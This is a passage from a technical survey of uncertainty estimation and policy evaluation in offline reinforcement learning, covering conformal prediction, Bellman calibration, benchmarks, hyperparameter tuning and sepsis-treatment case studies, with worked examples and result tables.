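Here ρ is the ratio for one step, so the estimator again multiplies ratios across steps. The usual interval is computed from the spread of these estimates over episodes, and it omits the bias that remains when both the model and the weights are wrong. A bad model can also make the interval too wide to be useful. On HalfCheetah, where deep Q-learning failed to find an accurate Q-function, Mandyam and colleagues report a doubly robust interval about 5 × 10³¹ wide.

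### Conformal prediction

Bootstrap and central-limit intervals rely on large samples or a good model. *Conformal prediction* relies on a ranking argument instead:

1. Train any predictor of the return on one part of the data.
2. On 99 further cases, record the size of the prediction error.
3. Assume that the new case is *exchangeable* with those 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely.
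4. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error with probability at least 95%.

If the prediction for the new case is 40 and the 95th smallest error is 12, the interval is 28 to 52. Even a terrible predictor gives a valid interval, though a wide one. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 cases.

The guarantee is an average over new cases, so a method could reach 95% coverage with intervals that are always right for the mildest 95% of patients and always wrong for the most severely ill 5%.

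A change of policy breaks exchangeability because the recorded errors come from the behaviour policy's episodes. *Weighted conformal prediction* corrects for this by counting each recorded error in proportion to its importance weight. The new case also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite.

In the ten-step example, a new episode under the target policy has a weight of 1,024. If the dataset contains one match, the match and the new episode each have half the total weight, so the 95% interval is unbounded. The interval becomes finite only with at least 19 matches, which take about 19,500 episodes on average to collect. An unbounded interval reflects the uncertainty far better than the central-limit interval from 0 to 0.

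The same ranking argument can help set a penalty. UNIQ, a 2026 method, uses conformal calibration to set its degree of pessimism. One general way to do this is to divide each held-out error by the ensemble's standard deviation at that point. If the 95th smallest of 99 such ratios is 3.2, the learner subtracts 3.2 standard deviations from its estimate. This would correct the arbitrary scale of ensemble disagreement for actions like the recorded ones. But the held-out cases come from the behaviour policy, so the guarantee does not extend to the unfamiliar actions for which pessimism matters most.

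### Returns that never end

Weights over whole episodes become useless when episodes are long, and a return with no final step never appears in the data at all. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, address both problems with a *pseudo-return*, which uses k recorded rewards and fills in the rest from a learned return distribution:

G̃ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γᵏZ

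Z is a random draw from the learned distribution at the state reached after k steps. The method then works as follows:

1. Learn the return distribution from half the data, using quantiles as in QR-DQN.
2. Compute pseudo-returns on the other half, and record how far each is from the predicted average.
3. Draw a random subsample in which each segment's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. The weight combines only k action ratios with a correction for how common the starting state is.
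4. Take the conformal interval from this subsample.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 50 or 100 subsamples, and keep the values that lie in enough of the intervals.

The result is a prediction interval for one return. Gan and colleagues mostly use a simple error measure that makes each subsample's interval equally wide in every state, however risky the state is.

As the calibration data grow without limit, interval coverage is at least

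1 − α − (average weight error)/2 − √(2Lγᵏ W)

where 1 − α is the stated coverage, L is the highest density of the true return, and W is the expected Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions in the worst state. A larger k makes the last term smaller but the weights harder to estimate. The guarantee is weak unless the learned distribution is already good. With γ = 0.8, L = 0.15, W = 0.5 and perfect weights, a 90% interval has a guaranteed coverage of only 55% for k = 1 and 68% for k = 5.

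Measured coverage was much better. One test used a two-state process with γ = 0.8 and 400 recorded sequences of 30 steps each. The behaviour policy left the first state with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.8, while the target policy used 0.5 and 0.7. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions for intervals with 90% stated coverage.

| Recorded rewards used (k) | Interval coverage | Average width |
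|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.26 |

Taking quantiles directly from the learned distribution gave coverage below 90%, which the conformal step corrected. Gan and colleagues also report coverage near 90% on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, but the interval widths and coverage varied more between runs.

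The shift between policies was mild in the two-state test. By the formula for effective sample size, weights over five steps would keep nearly four fifths of the sample, and weights over all 30 steps would still keep about a fifth. Gan and colleagues also used long simulated returns to choose the setting for combining the subsamples' intervals. For k = 2, coverage ranged from 91% to 96% depending on that setting, and an offline user would have no such returns to guide the choice.

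### PERRY: adding simulated episodes

When real episodes are scarce, a learned model can simulate more, but simply pooling them with the real ones can produce misleading intervals. In PERRY, Mandyam and colleagues added simulated episodes to ordinary importance sampling, and the 95% intervals were narrow and missed the true value on all four problems. On a simulated sepsis task, the interval was 0.008 wide and near zero, while the true value was −0.56.

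DR-PPI, their method for a policy's average return, uses the real data to correct the simulation:

1. Split the real episodes into two halves and train a generative model on the first.
2. Simulate many episodes under the target policy and average their returns.
3. For each real episode in the second half, subtract the average simulated return from the same starting state from the real episode's weighted return, ρG.
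4. Add the average of these differences to the simulated average.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

If the simulated average is 12 and the average difference is −2, the estimate is 10. The differences measure the model's bias, so adding their average corrects for it. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and its coverage approaches 95% as the numbers of real and simulated episodes grow.

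More simulation can shrink the uncertainty in step 2 almost to nothing, but not the uncertainty in step 4, which depends on the importance weights and the number of real episodes. This probably explains why the gains over plain importance sampling were small. The table gives the widths of 95% intervals, all of which contained the true value. MIMIC-IV is a database of hospital records.

| Problem | True value | Importance sampling, central limit | Importance sampling, bootstrap | DR-PPI |
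|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −429 | 1,930 | 1,982 | 1,918 |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 281.9 | 271.7 | 281.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.746 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

Only the sepsis simulator shows a clear improvement. Mandyam and colleagues attribute this to deterministic physics in HalfCheetah and a poor generative model for MIMIC-IV. They recommend using whichever of DR-PPI and bootstrapped importance sampling gives the narrower interval. This is risky because the narrower of two valid 95% intervals may have less than 95% coverage, since the rule favors intervals that are too narrow by chance.

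Their other method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for the value of a given starting state. It pairs each real episode with simulated ones from the same state, all under the behaviour policy, and records the differences in return. Weighted conformal prediction turns these differences into a band, which CP-Gen adds to the average simulated return under the target policy. An earlier method by Foffano, Russo and Proutière needed an integral that is hard to compute for continuous states. CP-Gen avoids this integral by averaging the weights of pairs with similar starting states and similar differences.

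The weight of a pair is the product of the ratios for both episodes. In the ten-step example, the weight is nonzero only if both episodes match the target sequence, which happens in about one pair in a million. One term in the bound on lost coverage grows as the neighbourhood of similar states shrinks, and it grows faster when there are more state variables. With HalfCheetah's 17 variables, halving the radius multiplies that term by about 47 million.

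Mandyam and colleagues repeated the experiments 50 times, or 25 for HalfCheetah, with a stated coverage of 95%.

| Problem | CP-Gen coverage | CP-Gen width | DR-PPI coverage | DR-PPI width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 98% | 5,577 | 96% | 1,951 |
| Sepsis simulator | 92% | 1.44 | 96% | 1.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 92% | 64.8 | 96% | 292 |
| MIMIC-IV | 94% | 0.21 | 98% | 1.16 |

With 50 repetitions, measured coverage would typically differ from a true coverage of 95% by about three percentage points by chance, so none of these figures is clearly too low. The widths are less encouraging, because an inventory interval 5,577 wide, for a value of about −400, is little help in judging whether the policy is any good.

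CP-Gen's guarantee also applies to the difference between one real and one simulated return, while the goal is to estimate an average. Mandyam and colleagues consider the guarantee sufficient for an average, but a rare, large loss can put the average difference outside the band. Suppose the real return equals the simulated one 99% of the time and is 1,000 lower otherwise. The middle 95% of the differences are all zero, so the band has no width, yet the policy's average return is 10 below the simulated average.

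Both methods sometimes cap importance weights at √n, and the theory does not account for the resulting bias. In the ten-step example, the cap would reduce the weight of a match from 1,024 to about 32. The average estimate would then be 0.03 instead of 1, and the intervals would be narrow enough to exclude the true value.

### Bellman calibration

An interval around a badly scaled value estimate starts in the wrong place. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore propose checking the estimate itself. A value function v is *Bellman calibrated* if, among states with the same predicted value, the average temporal-difference target under the target policy equals that value:

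v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)]

The true value function passes this test, but so do some inaccurate ones. If two equally common states both have a predicted value of 10, and one ends with a reward of 5 and the other with 15, the predictions are calibrated on average but each is off by 5. The test is useful because it requires only one-step records, not complete returns from the target policy.

If the predictions fail the test, the analyst can repair them by grouping states by predicted value and replacing each group's value with its average target. The analyst then repeats this, because changing the values also changes the targets. If the machine's working state has a predicted value of 20 under "always fast", and a fifth of the fast steps in a new calibration sample end in a breakage, the value falls to 16.4, then 13.8, and eventually to the correct 7.1. Without the new sample, the value would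 have stayed at 20, because none of the five earlier fast steps ended in a breakage.

Recalibration can correct the scale of the predictions but cannot separate states to which the original predictor gave the same value. In a simulation where the rewards changed after data collection, van der Laan and Kallus trained a Q-function on 2,000 old records and recalibrated it on 100 new ones. Recalibration reduced the mean squared error of its values by 37%, so it may be a good use for a small number of new trials.

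The benefit was smaller for a well-trained network on D4RL's medium hopper dataset. Across 11 target policies, the best calibration method reduced two estimates of calibration error by 21% and 23%, but it reduced the error in the policies' estimated values by only 2%.

*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) applies the idea to a different importance weight, the *occupancy ratio*. This ratio compares how often the two policies visit a state and take an action there, so it involves no product over time. In the ten-step example, suppose each reward depends only on the step number and the current action. The behaviour policy takes the right action half the time at every step, so the weight is 2 instead of 1,024, and about 500 of the 1,000 episodes help to estimate each reward. If rewards depend on all the earlier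 actions, the state has to include them, and the weight at the last step is again 1,024.

The data do not include the correct ratio, so algorithms must infer it from a balance condition. The weighted frequency of each state-action pair must equal its frequency at the start of episodes plus the discounted frequency of arrivals from previous pairs. Estimated ratios often violate this condition. Calibration rescales them, without changing their order, so that state-action pairs with the same ratio satisfy the condition on average.

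Van der Laan and Kallus tested this on 12 combinations of dataset and policy from D4RL and on a version of CartPole, with four algorithms for the initial ratios.

| Benchmark | Calibration error before | After | Policy-value error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL | 16.1 | 0.120 | 2.99 | 0.710 |
| CartPole | 0.00207 | 0.000196 | 0.176 | 0.110 |

Calibration reduced policy-value error on 11 of the 12 D4RL combinations. For neural FORE, one of the four algorithms, the error rose from 0.465 to 1.03. Neural FORE's original error was already lower than the average for all four algorithms after calibration, so calibration mostly improved estimates that were poor to begin with.

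The effect of calibration also depended on data coverage. Calibration reduced the D4RL policy-value error by 81% when the original weights had an effective sample size of at least half the dataset, and by 75% when the effective sample size was between a tenth and a half. Below a tenth, calibration increased the error by 17%.

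## How uncertainty estimates are tested without new data

Most of the interval coverage figures in the previous section came from simulators, where researchers could run the target policy and find its true value. A hospital with only patient records can't do this. It can hold out some records during training and check predictions against them, but those records contain only treatments that its doctors chose to give.

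An analyst can simulate the case of a drug that doctors never gave by deleting every record of one they did give, training on the rest, and comparing the estimated uncertainty about the deleted drug with the actual error. This test is imperfect because the doctors had reasons to use the deleted drug and may have had reasons to avoid the ones they never gave.

Many papers report only the score of the policy trained with an uncertainty estimate, but that score is not a reliable test of the estimate itself. A policy can score well despite a poor estimate, for example when an exaggerated penalty keeps it close to expert behaviour. An accurate estimate also does little to improve a policy if the penalty based on it is too small to change the policy's behaviour.

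### Measures of the estimate itself

Researchers have to measure interval coverage over many datasets, because each dataset gives one interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't. Coverage also means little without width, because a method that gives an unbounded interval for 95% of datasets and a single wrong number for the rest has exactly 95% coverage. The *interval score* combines coverage and width. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, and lower is better. If the true value is 55, an interval from 28 to 52 scores 24 + 40 × 3 = 144, while one from 20 to 60 scores 40.

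Another measure is the correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the size of the error in the value. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate can have a low correlation, because an uncertain prediction is sometimes right by luck. Suppose half the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the other half are normal with a standard deviation of 2, and the learner knows which standard deviation applies to each prediction. The correlation is only 0.39. The best correlation that Diaz-Bone and colleagues found on ordinary prediction datasets, 0.304, may therefore be better than it looks.

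AUROC, the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a familiar one, depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. In a test on a simulated cart and pole, Diaz-Bone and colleagues labelled states as familiar or unfamiliar by estimating how often the policy visited nearby states. But a rarely visited state doesn't necessarily have an uncertain value, because all the actions there may lead to the same well-known state.

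These measures can all miss errors in *joint predictions*, which concern several outcomes at once. Suppose a new drug works either for everyone or for no one, with equal probability, and ten patients receive it. A learner that treats the patients as independent gives ten recoveries a probability of 1/1,024, while one that accounts for the drug's shared effect gives them a probability of 1/2. Both give each patient a 50% chance of recovery, so scoring one patient at a time can't distinguish them. If all ten recover, the joint log loss, −log P(all ten outcomes), is 6.93 for the first learner and 0.69 for the second.

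"Epistemic Neural Networks" (Osband et al.) argues for joint tests on these grounds. The test inputs have to be related, because if the ten patients receive ten unrelated drugs, the two learners make almost the same joint prediction.

### A good ranking on the wrong scale

An uncertainty estimate can rank every error correctly and still lead to the worst choice. In one example, the learner overestimates the values of four actions by 1, 2, 3 and 4.

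| Action | Estimated value | True value | Estimated uncertainty | Value minus uncertainty | Value minus 10 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9 |
| B | 10.5 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| C | 11 | 8 | 0.3 | 10.7 | 8 |
| D | 11.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 11.1 | 7.5 |

The estimated uncertainty has a correlation of 1 with the error. If C and D are the unfamiliar actions, the AUROC for detecting them from the uncertainty is also 1. Yet a learner that subtracts the uncertainty from its value estimates picks D, the worst action, and intervals extending two uncertainties either side of the estimates contain none of the true values.

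Multiplying the uncertainty by ten corrects both faults, but rescaling changes neither the correlation nor AUROC, so they can't be used to identify ten as the right factor. Multiplying by 100 would also make the learner choose A, but the interval for A would then run from −10 to 30, which is too wide to help anyone decide whether to use A.

### Final return as evidence

The usual test is to run the trained policy in a simulator and report its return. Users care about this result, but it depends on the whole system, including the Q-function, the policy's training and the dataset.

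In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues showed that a good return does not prove that an offline algorithm learned from its rewards. They trained algorithms on common benchmark datasets with wrong rewards, such as zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward. On many datasets, the policies still did well by the true rewards. The researchers attribute this to pessimism combined with bias in the data. If most of the recorded episodes show a robot running without falling, a policy that avoids unfamiliar states will also tend to keep running, whatever rewards it was trained on.

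A high return on such datasets doesn't even establish that the learner used the rewards, so it is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates were accurate. A better test would be to shuffle the penalties among actions, keeping their average size the same, and check whether the return falls.

### What the benchmarks vary

D4RL's datasets vary in quality, coverage and size, but the demonstrator or the task usually changes along with the size, so a low score on a small dataset could have causes other than its size. D4RL's robot tasks are also deterministic, so they can't test whether a learner distinguishes randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to limited data.

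NeoRL, which Qin and co-authors released in 2021, provides datasets of about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 recorded episodes per task. Its behaviour policies explore little, like real operators, and some of its tasks, such as an industrial control problem, are noisy. It also provides separate test data for checking a policy before deployment. Qin and co-authors found that on many datasets, existing algorithms struggled to beat the behaviour policy with its randomness removed, and that off-policy evaluation hardly helped.

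NeoRL-2, its 2025 successor, adds delayed effects, outside disturbances, safety limits and data from conventional controllers. Current methods again often failed to beat the policies that had produced the data. NeoRL-2 has only one dataset for each of its seven tasks, so it provides little evidence about how performance changes with dataset size.

OGBench (2024) tests whether an agent can learn from recorded data to reach many different goals. Its datasets range from long, purposeful paths to short fragments and random wandering, but the standard ones are large. Some of its mazes have teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, one of which is a dead end. A learner that judges a teleporter by its luckiest outcome will overvalue it, and D4RL's robot tasks can hardly reveal this mistake.

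DOPE, a 2021 benchmark for off-policy evaluation, provides existing datasets and policies whose true values are known. It scores a method by its absolute error, by the rank correlation between estimated and true values, and by *regret*, the return lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. It doesn't score intervals, so reporting uncertainty accurately doesn't improve a method's score.

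### Experiments that shrink the dataset

Some researchers keep the task fixed and reduce the amount of data. Chenreddy and Delage did this when they compared uncertainty sets, and the ellipsoid gained most on the smallest RiverSwim and LunarLander datasets. The table also includes the middle sizes and another task, Machine Replacement, in which an agent decides when to replace a deteriorating machine.

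| Task and data | SAC-N | Ellipsoid | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Replacement, 10 records per state | 84 | 90 | 93 |
| Machine Replacement, 100 records per state | 97 | 95 | 93 |
| RiverSwim, 100 records per state | 96 | 98 | 5 |
| CartPole, 10,000 records | 96 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 records | 93 | 101 | 89 |

On Machine Replacement, neither method matched the behaviour policy with 10 records per state. With 100, both beat it, and SAC-N did slightly better than the other method. The behaviour policies took a random action 10% of the time, so few actions would be missing from the larger datasets. This makes these tests easier than the hospital's problem with a drug that nobody has received.

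Other experiments show the expected decline with less data but do not measure uncertainty. *SR-Reward* (2025) cut the number of expert demonstrations in steps from 500 to 10, and performance fell for every agent, whether it learned from true or estimated rewards. The paper attributes this more to the offline algorithms' need for data than to the quality of the estimated rewards. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) evaluated robot policies using 50, 100 and 150 episodes. Its method became more accurate and its results less variable with more episodes, but it recognised success better than the baselines even with the smallest datasets.

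*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) introduces FOCAL, a method designed to achieve a high return while keeping the safety cost of each episode below a limit. When the researchers trained it on 25% or 50% of the recorded episodes, its return generally fell but its cost stayed within the limit. An earlier method, FISOR, had similar results.

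They also trained FOCAL on only the 20% of episodes with the lowest cost, which removed most examples of behaviour near the limit. The measured cost was 0.00 on all three tasks, while the normalised return ranged from 0.27 for Hopper to 0.94 for HalfCheetah. The zero cost is reassuring about safety, but a policy that copied these episodes would probably have had a low cost too.

### Tuning in the true environment

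Almost every method in the earlier sections has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the length of a simulated rollout. Researchers commonly train a policy for each of many settings, run each policy in the true environment and report the best result.

Those runs are easy to do in a simulator, but in a real application they require the trials that offline learning is meant to avoid. D4RL's dataset of human demonstrations with a pen has 5,000 steps, or about 200 per demonstration. Testing 20 settings for ten episodes each, at 200 steps per episode, would take about 40,000 steps, eight times the size of the dataset.

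Choosing settings by the learner's own value estimates avoids these trials. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), researchers trained policies that hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. They first tuned the policies in a simulator that stood in for the real environment. They then tried selecting policies offline by the Q-function's average value at the end of training. This rule can favour settings that cause the most overestimation. After the machine's five lucky fast steps, for example, the rule would choose always running fast.

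A separate model of the environment provides a check that does not depend on the learner's Q-function. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses one to choose settings for an agent that will keep learning after deployment. The model predicts what happens next from the most similar recorded transitions. The agent learns inside the model with each setting, and the return it earns there is that setting's score. The scores are only as reliable as the model's predictions.

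Good default settings would also reduce the need for trials. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) trained policies on 114 datasets and derived defaults that transfer across datasets. It also found that the choice of settings can change which algorithm ranks first in a comparison.

### Unifloral: the same number of trials for every method

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, treat these trials as part of a method's cost. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, so that nobody can choose a new range for every dataset. Their procedure, published with a software library called Unifloral, then works as follows:

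1. Draw settings at random from the range, train 20 policies, and record the returns of many episodes for each.
2. Pick eight of the policies at random.
3. Let a bandit algorithm decide which of the eight to try next. Each trial reveals the return of one episode, and the algorithm favours policies with high upper confidence bounds.
4. After each trial, find the policy that currently looks best and note its true average return.
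5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 500 times and average the results.

The resulting curve shows how good a policy the user can expect after a given number of trials. Papers that tune without a limit report only the quality reached after many trials.

Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets. No algorithm did well everywhere, but the two strongest overall, ReBRAC and IQL, compute no uncertainty estimate. ReBRAC, which penalises distance from the recorded actions, was best at some number of trials on five datasets, and IQL on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, a related model-based method, never ranked above sixth and failed to beat plain copying. This was despite help from the researchers, who followed earlier work in giving the learned models the true rule for when an episode ends.

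Some of the model-based methods' poor results come from parts other than their models and penalties. Jackson and colleagues built MoBRAC by keeping MOPO's learned model and training the policy with ReBRAC instead of MOPO's usual algorithm. By their count, MoBRAC beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. Comparing whole algorithms can therefore make an uncertainty estimate look better or worse than it is, because unrelated parts also affect the results.

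Agand and Chen's tests of MoReBRAC come closer to isolating the effect of the uncertainty filters. On medium and full-replay data, ReBRAC scored 83.39 with their filtered simulated data and 83.37 without it, even though their environment model also drew on other D4RL datasets.

More trials did not always lead to a better choice in Unifloral's tests. Some ReBRAC policies for the hopper had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum. Jackson and colleagues call such policies *distractor policies*. Suppose four of the eight policies always score 80, and the other four are distractors that score 100 with probability 0.3 and 50 otherwise, an average of 65. After one trial, a user who chooses the only policy tested has a 50% chance of choosing a distractor. After one trial of each policy, the chance that a distractor looks best is 76%, because it takes only one score of 100 to beat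 the policies that score 80. Further trials of the same policies would eventually correct this, but a user limited to eight trials would do better to stop after the first.

### Few random seeds

Training the same algorithm twice on the same data can give very different policies, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Researchers average results over several *seeds*, the numbers that fix this randomness, but often use only three to five.

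*Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two versions of a method that switches between a learned policy and imitation. One version adjusts to an estimate of the randomness in the data, and the other uses a fixed value. With five seeds on the hopper's expert data, they scored 37.8 ± 38.9 and 25 ± 25.3, respectively. If these spreads are standard deviations, the difference of 12.8 has a standard error of about 21, so it could easily be chance. A difference of that size would need more than 50 seeds per version to reach two standard errors. On the walker's expert data, the versions scored 105.4 and 80.9, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors, which is much more convincing.

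Tuning makes the problem worse through the optimizer's curse. Suppose every setting is equally good, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10, and researchers average three seeds per setting. The best of 20 settings will look about 11 points better than it is, while the best of three will look about 5 points better. A method tuned over 20 settings can therefore appear to beat an equally good method tuned over three by about 6 points. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds removes the bias.

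### SOReL: predicting a policy's value offline

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) presents SOReL, an algorithm intended to remove online trials from both tuning and the final check. SOReL trains an ensemble of environment models with fixed random priors and treats the ensemble as an approximate posterior. It then trains a policy with memory in environments drawn from the ensemble, as NEUBAY does.

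They choose the model's settings with a quantity called the *posterior information loss*, or PIL:

PIL = E_θ E_(s,a) [KL(P\*(s, a) ‖ P_θ(s, a))]

P\* is the true distribution of the reward and next state, and P_θ is the prediction of one model from the posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The averages are over the posterior and over the states and actions that a policy visits, with more weight on those early in an episode because an error there affects more of what follows.

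If the models predict normal distributions with a known variance σ², the PIL for one predicted number splits into two parts:

PIL = (average prediction − true mean)²/(2σ²) + (variance among predictions)/(2σ²)

Suppose the true mean is 10, σ² is 1, and two models predict 11 and 13. The average prediction is 12, so the error term is 4/2 = 2, while the variance term is only 1/2. The predictions are closer together than their accuracy justifies. If the models had predicted 10 and 14, both terms would be 2, so the disagreement would match the error, but the PIL would be 4 instead of 2.5. Fellows and colleagues therefore look for settings that make the PIL small while keeping the two terms roughly equal.

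This balance checks the scale of the uncertainty, which correlation and AUROC cannot do. But it only checks averages, so an ensemble that is overconfident about one treatment and too uncertain about another could still pass.

### From the PIL to a bound on regret

Regret here means the difference between the expected return of the best possible policy and that of the learned one. The argument linking it to the PIL has four steps:

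1. The regret is at most twice the largest gap, over all policies, between a policy's return in the true environment and its average return under the posterior.
2. At each step, the gap in expected reward is at most the range of possible rewards times the *total variation distance* between the true and predicted histories. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event.
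3. The total variation distance is at most √(1 − exp(−KL)).
4. The divergence between whole histories adds up over steps, and averaging over the horizon turns it into PIL/(1 − γ).

The result is

regret ≤ 2R_max √(1 − exp(−PIL/(1 − γ)))

where R_max is the largest possible regret and the PIL is the highest for any policy. The bound tells the user nothing new unless it is below R_max, which requires a PIL below about 0.029 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0029 for γ = 0.99.

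The theorem needs the PIL for the states and actions that any policy might visit, but SOReL estimates the error term only on the recorded ones. The hospital cannot measure the error for a drug that no patient received. Fellows and colleagues reply that the ensemble's predictions should differ more for unrecorded states and actions, which would increase the variance. Young's results on ensembles suggest that the size of this difference may depend on the designer's choice of prior.

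The expected regret falls at the rate √(d/((1 − γ)N)), where d is the number of model parameters and N the number of recorded transitions, so four times as much data halves it. Fellows and colleagues describe this as the best possible rate for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. They assume that such a model can represent the true environment, and that averages over the data approach the averages that matter for the policy. The second assumption fails if the data lack relevant actions. If no model in the class matches the true environment, part of the bound remains no matter how much data is available.

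The rate also gives little information about a small dataset, because it contains an unknown constant. With a constant of 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound would fall below R_max only after about 35 transitions per parameter.

### The predictive median

Once the model's settings are fixed, SOReL trains a policy for each candidate set of policy-training settings. It simulates each policy in environments drawn from the posterior and estimates the policy's value as the median return. It then selects the settings with the highest median. The spread of the simulated returns indicates how reliable the estimate is.

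A few models with absurd predictions have little effect on the median. If five models predict returns of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 900, the median is 100 and the mean is 258. But the median can also hide rare disasters. A policy that earns 100 in 90% of simulations and loses 1,000 in the rest has a median of 100 and a mean of −10. Choosing the highest median would favour that policy over one that always earns 90, so in safety-critical applications users would need to look at the lower tail as well.

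Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on five simulated tasks. They increased the dataset size and compared each estimate of the policy's return with its real return. For two tasks, they report the average absolute error of both SOReL and fitted Q-evaluation.

| Task | SOReL | Fitted Q-evaluation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 120 | 470 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 70 | 550 | 0.13 |

On average, SOReL's error is less than a quarter of fitted Q-evaluation's, though on HalfCheetah alone it is slightly more than a quarter. The HalfCheetah figures exclude dataset sizes at which the two terms of the PIL were out of balance. Excluding them is fair when testing SOReL's rule for when to trust an estimate, but a user with one of those datasets would have no usable estimate. When SOReL was wrong with little data, it tended to underestimate the return, which is safer than overestimating it.

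The true returns consistently fell within the range of simulated returns once the PIL was balanced. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a coverage result, because the range had no stated probability and the experiment used only three seeds. To save computation, the researchers also kept the model's settings fixed as the data grew and tuned the policy's settings at a single dataset size.

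Before relying on the estimate, a user therefore needs data that cover what the policy will do and a model that can represent the environment. The two terms of the PIL should also be small and close to each other, and the simulated returns should have a narrow spread. For the hopper, the two terms were close but the returns were widely spread, so the median alone would have given too much confidence. Fellows and colleagues provided coverage by collecting datasets with poor, medium and expert behaviour, but a hospital usually can't do this.

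### TOReL: tuning other algorithms

On narrow benchmark data, specialised methods can outperform SOReL. TOReL applies the same tuning procedure to those methods, using the simulated return only to rank their settings. Even estimates that are far too high can work for ranking if they are too high by a similar amount for every setting.

Fellows and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and real returns across settings. The table gives the number of datasets on which this correlation was above 0.5 and statistically significant.

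| Algorithm tuned | Strong positive correlation |
|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 7 of 8 datasets |
| MOReL | 5 of 6 |
| MOPO | 4 of 6 |
| IQL | 2 of 8 |

On the ten combinations where standard off-policy evaluation was also tested, TOReL had a strong correlation on six, fitted Q-evaluation on four, and importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator on one each. For ReBRAC on the two robot-hand datasets, importance sampling had a correlation of −0.66, so it tended to rank the worse settings higher.

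Predicted returns can correlate highly with true returns and still lead to a poor final choice. If five settings have true returns of 0, 0, 0, 80 and 90, and predicted returns of 0, 0, 0, 95 and 85, the correlation is 0.99 but the user picks the second-best policy. The number of real trials the procedure saves is therefore a more useful measure. With ReBRAC, the bandit procedure from Unifloral needed between 5,000 and 36,000 steps in the true environment to match TOReL's choice on four datasets, and never matched it on the walker within the trials allowed.

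TOReL's ranking failed badly in one case, MOReL on the walker's medium-replay data. The correlation was −0.53, so the settings TOReL ranked higher tended to do worse in the true simulator. The researchers could detect this only because they had that simulator to check against.

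## Evidence from medicine, robotics and language models

Data can be scarce outside simulation. Hospitals have only their past records, a robot may break things during training, and human judgements of a language model's answers take time and money to collect. In each case, the practical test of an uncertainty estimate is whether it leads to better decisions.

### Learning sepsis treatment from records

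Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and may have to adjust the doses many times before they know whether the patient will survive. The AI Clinician (Komorowski and co-authors, 2018) was an early attempt to learn these doses from hospital records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Clinician grouped patients' measurements into clusters, treated each cluster as a state, and ranked every combination of doses by its estimated value.

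A learner that ranks every possible dose tends to select those whose values it overestimates. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how this can affect patients. Komorowski co-wrote the paper, but it examines policies similar to the AI Clinician, not the AI Clinician itself. It used data from 19,275 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The only reward came at the end and depended on whether the patient survived.

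The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no equally sick patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated doing almost nothing as possibly better.

The recommendations were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues assigned each patient's condition to one of 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, and using 200 clusters reduced the agreement to 14%. An interval for the value of one such policy would omit this uncertainty because it treats the clusters as fixed.

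Evaluation was difficult because importance sampling could use only patients whose doctors had made every choice the policy would have made, and a record could contain up to 20 decisions. If doctors agree with a policy on half of all decisions, independently at each step, about one patient in 8,000 matches it over an average stay of 13 steps, and each test set had only about 3,900 patients.

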